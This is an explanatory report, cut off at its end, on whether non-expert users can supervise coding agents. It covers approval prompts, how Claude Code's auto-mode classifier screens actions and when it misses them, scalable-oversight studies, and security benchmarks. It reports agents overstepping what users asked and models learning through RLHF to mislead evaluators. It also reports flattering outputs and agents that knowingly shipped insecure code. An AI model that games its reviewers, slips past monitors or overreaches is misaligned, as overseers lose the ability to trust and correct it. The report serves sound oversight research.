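An approval prompt gives the user a last chance to stop an agent before it deletes a file or sends data. In manual mode, a coding agent's model proposes an action, such as a terminal command, and the harness holds it for approval. The user sees the command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind. If the user allows it, the harness runs the command, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. A day's work can produce hundreds of prompts.

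To answer one well, the user has to know what the command does, what it would affect at that moment and whether the task calls for it. Suppose the shop owner builds the portal with a coding agent on their own computer, and the agent asks to run this:

```
git reset --hard
```

The command throws away edits made since the last save to the project's version history. The owner loses almost nothing if the agent saved a minute ago, but may lose a day's work if it last saved yesterday. The prompt looks the same either way, so the owner would have to recognize the command and then find out when the agent last saved.

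Other commands are even harder to judge from their text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To judge the command, the user would have to read the script. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval contributed to 80.

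### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

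The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The auto mode classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The reported overlaps give the full picture:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

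Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they blocked just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They might have been more alert with fewer prompts to answer, though.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands and still approved about 874.

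The experiment can't show that lack of skill explains those 874. Anthropic calls the testers "professional" but doesn't report how much they knew about programming or security, so it is unclear how many could have explained what the command would do. They also had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably have assumed that a research vendor wouldn't let them damage anything. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

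We would have learned much more about non-experts from a comparison between testers who could read the commands and testers who couldn't. If both groups had blocked about 14%, the likely problem would be a lack of attention or motivation, but if those who could read the commands had blocked 40% and the others 5%, it would likely be a lack of skill.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In real use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their hit rate was about 11 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, so they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones a little better than chance. That is still a very weak review. By the formula for false assurance given earlier, a hit rate of 13.6% does more harm than good if the prompts lead people to expose about 16% more to the agent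 than they otherwise would.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, and most commands probably are routine.

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. A plan arrives before the work starts instead of every few seconds, and it is written in ordinary language that users can compare with what they wanted. Users also often reject a plan because they want something different, which requires no knowledge of security. The contrast with permission prompts therefore fits both lack of attention and lack of skill, since plans are rarer and also easier to understand.

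Users' own accounts provide better evidence of habituation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

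Many people avoid the interruptions by turning off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful with approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for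 how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

These developers had enough skill to review code, and many said they did so carefully, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole reason they approved actions without checking them closely. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several types of risky action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, without a close look. A diff gives reviewers something concrete to check, but only if they can read it.

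### How the classifier decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained how auto mode replaces most of these prompts:

1. The harness allows some actions immediately. These include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything the user has permitted with a narrow rule. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
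2. The harness sends everything else to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions.
4. A quick first pass decides whether to block the action and leans towards blocking. If it flags something, a slower second pass reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
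5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate filter scans web pages, files and other material that the agent reads. If it detects a possible prompt injection, it adds a warning for the agent.

The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorize the agent to delete branches (parallel versions of a project) from a server that colleagues share. Once someone has explained what the command would do, a user needs little technical skill to say whether they authorized it.

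This design protects the shop owner from some damaging actions but not from the flaw in the portal. The agent writes the portal's code inside the project folder, so in the March design those edits never reached the classifier. Anthropic justified this partly because people can review such edits through version control, the record of every change to a project, but the owner can't review the code themselves.

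The fallback in the fifth step is also awkward for a non-expert. By the time Claude Code starts asking again, the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous and blocked, and the user has to decide whether to let it do more. The user then has good reason to pay attention, but may not understand the commands any better than before.

### What changed between March and August

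Auto mode performed worse in the March figures. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts and that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second pass reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased misses. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

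The 17% in March and the 11% that the classifier missed in the August experiment don't show that it improved. The March test used real actions by agents that were trying to help, while the August test used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. There are better signs of progress elsewhere. Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved changes and whether the agent is about to send code somewhere public. On attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Automated permission systems still missed some actions beyond the agent's authority in an independent benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts, as Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

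The larger change was in what Anthropic compared the classifier with. In March, it recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise skip permissions, and said that for someone who carefully approved every action, the switch was "arguably a regression". In August, it made auto mode the default because typical users don't review carefully. These statements can both be true, since a careful expert may still lose something by switching. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that advice is little help to someone who can't tell what the changes do.

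In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### What skilled developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. They chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, who should be among the people best able to supervise an agent.

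These developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They broke large tasks into small ones, partly so that the results would be easier to check. While the agent worked, most of the developers rarely watched it, and those who did look at its log or reasoning tended to skim.

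Most of the checking came afterwards, and much of it relied on shortcuts. Some developers reviewed the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests only cover what someone thought to test. Many checked summaries and file names for anything odd. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

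Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a reasonable response to having too much to review. The shortcuts save attention, and a developer with doubts can still open the code and work out what it does. But the developers also tended to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar, which is a different problem. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit".

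That developer clearly paid attention but didn't know enough Go to recognize a faulty line that looked fine. Switching languages had made an experienced programmer a non-expert reviewer, and the shop owner is in that position with every line of the portal.

### How much a warning helps

If people miss flaws because they aren't paying attention, telling them to look for one should help. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested this in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) with 146 people, most of them professional developers. Each reviewed a short piece of code for managing employees' holidays. 80 of them got code that was open to SQL injection, and the other 66 got code that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which users could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what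 kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

Eighty people missed the flaw at first, and the warning helped 20 of them find it. Those 20 had the skill but hadn't used it. Most of the other 60 probably lacked some of the knowledge they needed, though a few may still have been careless. Several mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability, which suggests they were searching but didn't know what a vulnerability looks like.

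After the warning, nearly half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number did. SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognizable pattern, so a reminder is often enough. Reviewers had to work out for themselves how someone might abuse the code to find the other flaw. The missing check in the shop portal seems more like the unchecked number, because there is no suspicious line to recognize.

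In a later experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to different instructions. The code they reviewed wrote customers' passwords to an error log and used an outdated method of scrambling them. With no special instructions, 1 of 33 people (3%) found the first flaw and 7 (21%) found the second. A single sentence telling people to look for security problems raised those figures to 19 of 41 (46%) and 25 of 41 (61%).

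This is strong evidence that inattention to security causes many misses. But more than half of the people told to look for security problems still missed the password in the log. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers cut it to seven questions relevant to the code. Two security engineers who tried the exercise beforehand spotted both flaws, so people with the right training could find them.

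Most participants in both experiments were programmers, not security specialists, and the code was under 200 lines. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), OWASP has called secure code review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early. Review may well be that effective when the reviewer knows security, but these results give little reason to expect the same from everyone who can read code.

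### What would tell the two problems apart

Habituation affects both experts and beginners, so both should benefit from fewer prompts, whether a classifier removes the routine ones or a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Lack of skill would remain a problem even if the agent asked only once and the user had plenty of time to answer. For example, the shop owner could not learn from the prompt what `git reset --hard` would delete, however long they studied it.

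When a prompt is easier to understand, non-experts can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of ordinary tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

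This task was easier because the prompts described everyday actions, the participants had practised on examples, and over a third of the actions deserved a refusal. There were also only 18 prompts, so people had little time to get used to them. The experiment can't show how much each of these helped, but it shows that people without technical training will refuse an agent fairly often when they can see that it is doing something they didn't ask for.

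Yan also found that fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. A third group set rules in advance for what the agent could do, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group still blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and usually approved the action when asked. Reducing prompts probably helps more when people face hundreds than when they face 18.

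A few changes to an experiment like Anthropic's would help to separate the two problems:

| Change to the experiment | Result if attention is the problem | Result if skill is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Show the dangerous command first, before any others | People block it far more often than they would after 50 prompts | People block it about as rarely as they would later |
| Warn people that one of the next ten commands is dangerous | They refuse that command and allow the other nine | They refuse more commands of every kind, or the wrong one |
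| Ask people what the command would do | They answer correctly once they look | They guess or repeat the agent's description |
| Describe the effect in plain language | People who weren't reading still approve it | People who were reading now refuse it |

As with seeded faults, the warning test works only if the researchers also count refusals of safe commands. Otherwise, a beginner who refused seven out of ten commands at random would seem to do much better than 13.6%.

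## Can AI assistance turn a non-expert into a useful reviewer?

A shop owner who doesn't know what `git reset --hard` would delete can ask another AI system. The owner might be able to do a whole review this way, as long as they can tell good advice from bad. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. They were thinking of future systems, but the shop owner already depends on one that programs far better than the owner does.

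### Sandwiching

A fair test of AI assistance needs tasks that the reviewer can't do alone but that someone else can mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test, called sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model and can't consult the experts, who score the results at the end. If the non-experts' answers are nearly as good as the experts', the method of assistance works, at least for that task and model.

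Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialist exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
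| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assistance closed more than half the gap between the non-experts and the experts, and the participants did better than the model alone. They learned to ask for definitions before an answer, to restart the conversation to see if the model gave the same answer, and to ask for a quotation they could find in the story.

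The experiment had only four people per task after Bowman and colleagues removed one unusually good performer from each group. Participants could also learn which strategies worked because they saw the correct answer after every question, feedback a shop owner rarely gets.

Assistance also raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the four pooled their answers, the answers with the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check.

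### AI critics for code

To test AI assistance on code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on problems in a program. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one.

One of their examples is a task used by Perry and colleagues, in which a program must open files only from the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT's comment was that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named folder, such as `/safedir-private`. Someone who had never programmed might well understand that comment but would probably never have thought of the problem.

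CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They improved on CriticGPT mainly by removing false alarms.

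In another test, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". People then reviewed the answers it flagged, using its comments, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without comments, a second reviewer gave a "flawless" answer a rating that low only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because CriticGPT seems to have chosen the answers in the first group but not in the second. Most of the answers also weren't code.

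These reviewers could discard a false alarm because they could read the code. The experiment doesn't show that a non-programmer could do the same.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent looks for flaws.

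In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, without letting them read the story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy, while a more persuasive single adviser lowered it.

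Khan and colleagues stress that their results depend on the genuine quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

Recent experiments with people have found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while the accuracy of those with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, with no hidden text to quote from. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and again a single adviser didn't help.

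That gain is statistically significant, but guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make these people reliable. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but the shop owner has no other judges to combine votes with.

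Debaters can also sway judges with style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect. Still, security advice contains a lot of jargon, and a non-expert can't easily tell which of it is meaningful.

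### Does the person add anything to the AI's answer?

If a reviewer agrees with whatever the assistant concludes, the pair has the assistant's hit rate and false-alarm rate. That can be much better than the shop owner working alone, but the owner's approval then adds no protection, and people may assume it does. If an assistant and a human reviewer each miss 30% of flaws independently, together they miss 9%, but if the human just follows the assistant, they miss 30%.

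In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people add to a model's accuracy. They showed people the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model, was least confident, along with its two most likely answers and explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% with this help, but the model alone scored 37.7%. People were mostly adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be chance.

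How much an AI assistant helps depends partly on what it shows the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that people relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the debate experiments, where people did best with quotations they could trust. For code, though, the most direct evidence is the code itself, which a non-programmer can't read.

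The assistant may also be wrong. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and tended to favor detail and conventional practice, even where these contained the flaw. Software differs from research design, but a conventionally built portal that lacks an access check could mislead an AI reviewer for the same reason.

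Non-experts are likely to rely on an AI reviewer anyway. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities in nine AI-written scripts, on the grounds that someone who generates code with an AI system will probably review it with one too. The paper cautions that this isn't equivalent to an expert review, and it didn't test whether people could act on the findings.

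No published experiment seems to have given non-programmers AI assistance and measured how many security flaws they then caught. The wider field is also at an early stage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

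### What approval teaches a model

A weak review can affect more than the output under review if developers use the reviewer's approval to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If people can't see a flaw, they give the flawed output a good rating.

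Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers reject 5% of sound programs, 70% of programs with an obvious flaw and 10% of programs with a hidden flaw. A model that switches from obvious flaws to hidden ones raises its approval rate from 30% to 90%. Switching from hidden flaws to sound code adds only another five points. Training on these approvals therefore rewards hiding an obvious flaw far more than fixing a hidden one, even though nobody wants that and the model need not intend to deceive.

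If a reviewer rejects flawed code at rate h and sound code at rate f, the model's expected extra reward for writing sound code instead of flawed code is (1 − f) − (1 − h), or h − f, which is also the measure of the reviewer's skill. If this difference is zero, rewarding approval does not favor secure code. It can also be negative, since an owner might reject a portal whose access check wrongly locks out a customer and approve one with no check at all.

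Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. For programming, they observed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. They then rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, rather than training it directly on human ratings. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

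Before the model received this training, the students approved 29.6% of its wrong programs. Afterwards they approved 47.9%, although they spent slightly longer on each program. The model had barely become better at programming, but its wrong programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and often passed every test a student wrote. On questions about long stories, approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points, partly because the model learned to invent more convincing evidence for them.

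These were ordinary programming errors, not security flaws, and the students knew how to program. A non-programmer would probably have been easier to satisfy.

But the evidence has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found that, in the story task, it had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards wasn't given the story at all. Under those conditions, training could make the answers more persuasive but could hardly make them more accurate.

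The critics fixed one of the two versions of the story task, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was earning rewards by misleading. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

The programming result is more credible. The software had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun that experiment. In a reply published there, the original team defends the shortened texts as common practice and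 says real evaluators often can't read long sources either.

The size of the effect is uncertain, but both sides accept the mechanism. Chandna and colleagues say that it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god.

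Better feedback can reduce the problem. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on whether its answers were correct misled people far less often. In a study with 200 participants, *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that took the outcome into account. People were fairly satisfied with the first model at the time, but their satisfaction fell significantly once they learned how its advice had turned out. The second model served them better. Feedback on outcomes is harder to get in security, because the shop owner may not hear about a leak for months, or ever.

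Debate might also help during training, but the evidence so far comes from experiments with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate reduced the tendency to score well without doing the task properly. In another they cite, debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### The shop owner and the database rule

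Suppose the owner asks an assistant to review the portal, and it warns that a database rule lets any customer read every order. It quotes the rule:

```sql
create policy "Customers can view their orders"
on orders for select
to authenticated
using (true);
```

The rule's name describes what the owner wants. The last line should limit each customer to their own orders, but `true` adds no further condition, so any logged-in user can read every order. An owner who has never seen such a rule can't tell whether the assistant has explained it correctly, but they can check some parts of the warning.

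| Part of the warning | What the owner can check |
|---|---|
| Customers shouldn't see each other's orders | The owner decides this |
| The database contains the quoted rule | The owner can look for the same words in its settings |
| The rule exposes every order | The owner can try it with two test customers |
| The suggested change fixes the problem | The owner can repeat the test, but passing it proves less |
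| Nothing else exposes the orders | The owner has only the assistant's word |

The trial with two customers is the most useful check. The owner places an order as one customer, then logs in as the other and runs an assistant-written request for all orders in the database. If the first customer's order appears, the owner has seen the leak and no longer depends on the assistant's explanation. But a request that uses the administrator's key would return every order even if the rule were correct, and the owner might not notice which key it used.

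An empty result is much weaker evidence, because a mistake in the request could also produce it. Fixing the rule can also go wrong. In PostgreSQL, the database software in this example, a customer can read an order if any one ordinary access rule allows it. If the assistant adds a correct rule without removing the old one, the owner will see the new rule in the settings, but every order will still be exposed. Repeating the request would reveal this.

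If the owner would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily, they are only passing on the assistant's verdict. If the assistant had said the rule was safe and pointed to its reassuring name, most owners would probably have believed that too. Asking it to explain further, or asking a second assistant, may reveal a mistake, but if the two assistants disagree, the owner has to choose between explanations they can't judge. If the owner runs the trial, their decision depends on what the portal does.

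This kind of checking mostly reduces false alarms, as it did for the reviewers who worked with CriticGPT. If the assistant warns about 70% of flaws and the owner acts on 90% of those warnings, together they catch 63%, plus any others the owner would have noticed alone. For a missing access rule, the owner's chance of noticing alone is close to zero. To catch more, the owner needs a better assistant or a check that runs without being requested.

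## Which security checks should move to the model and the tools?

An automatic check runs whether or not the shop owner suspects a problem. How much it needs to catch depends on how often AI systems write insecure code when nobody reviews the result.

### Code that nobody reviews

The security company Veracode gives models ordinary programming tasks, without mentioning security, and tests the code for four kinds of vulnerability. In the latest round, which Veracode (2026) published on October 29, the average model wrote secure code in 62% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%. The average had been 56% in July. But models do very well on two of the flaws and very badly on the other two, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026):

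| Flaw | Secure answers, July 2026 | Secure answers, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Models have learned to copy the standard safe ways to encrypt a file or query a database. But Veracode has seen no improvement on log injection since it began testing in 2025. This flaw lets an attacker insert text into a program's records, for instance to forge entries. To prevent it, a model has to trace a visitor's text through every function on the way to the log.

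The rise from 56% to 62% may not mean much. Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from adding stronger models. The four rates for October also average only 50.4%, and Veracode hasn't explained the difference between that and 62%. It describes 73% as a record that beat the previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. Choosing a specialized model doesn't seem to help either. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models built for programming averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%.

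Access control, the most common problem in the audit of vibe-coded applications, isn't among the four flaws Veracode tests for. A model could score 100% and still omit the access check from the shop portal. Veracode also tests models without a harness, according to its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), whereas the owner uses an agent.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on 186 tasks taken from real projects. For each task, the researchers found a feature in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. They went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They then tested whether the new code worked and, separately, whether it had the old vulnerability. In one task, an agent's password check answered faster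 for some existing accounts than for accounts that didn't exist. Nobody would notice the difference by logging in, but an attacker could measure it to work out which usernames were real.

The agent that solved the most tasks in the original experiments used Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs an extended version of the benchmark on newer models. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for working code that was also secure. The share of working solutions that still had the vulnerability therefore fell from 79% to about 57%.

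These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had also got wrong at first. The fixes are public, though, and Compagna (2026) found that some agents recalled them instead of working out a secure solution. Scores also vary with the harness. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 19.0% for working and secure code in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, a rival product (Compagna, 2026).

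### Replaying 70 old mistakes

Deng and colleagues tested what would have prevented the vulnerabilities they found in their audit. For 70 of them, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The baseline combined an ordinary harness, the mid-range model GPT-5.6-Terra and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one part of it. Every configuration was run three times on every flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs.

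| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Harness with added security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
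| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |

The security instructions and the production request each cut the number of flaws by more than half. They differed by only two runs, so neither is clearly better. The strongest model did no better than the middle one, and asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped.

The detailed technical request did the most harm. Deng and colleagues saw from the agents' records that the agents followed its instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. A shop owner who copies technical instructions from a forum to sound more professional could therefore end up with a less secure portal.

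Only the comparisons between configurations are informative. All 70 flaws were ones that an agent had already introduced, and in 22.0% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, the outcome varied across three identical attempts. Some flaws would have disappeared by chance on a second attempt, so the 74% of baseline runs without the flaw don't show that agents have improved.

The remedies also worked better on some failures than on others. Most of the vulnerabilities in the audit came from missing protections that users don't know to ask for. These omissions recurred in 24.2% of baseline runs, 9.1% of runs with the security instructions and 6.1% of runs with the production request. But failures in which an agent postponed a security task and then forgot it recurred in 28.6% of runs, with or without the security instructions.

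Even the best configuration would leave many applications insecure. If an application had six places where such a flaw could return, each with an independent 11.0% chance, it would avoid all six flaws only about half the time, compared with about 17% of the time at the baseline rate.

Agents don't always act on the risks they notice. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still delivered the insecure code. It often left a comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

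*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov that found the same behaviour. Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks, including some from SusVibes, and got code that was both working and secure 24% to 36% of the time. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Making the model list the likely attacks before it started, a step called threat modelling, raised the rate to 43–49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, funded the study but says it didn't influence the conclusions.

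A general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on Kabanov's tasks from real projects, much less than the production request did in the replay experiment. This may be because the flaws differ. Many of those in the audit were elementary, such as a login page that doesn't check passwords, and a reminder may be enough to prevent them. SusVibes contains subtler flaws, and even when Zhao and colleagues told their agent which type of vulnerability to avoid, its rate of working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

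### Which judgement each control removes

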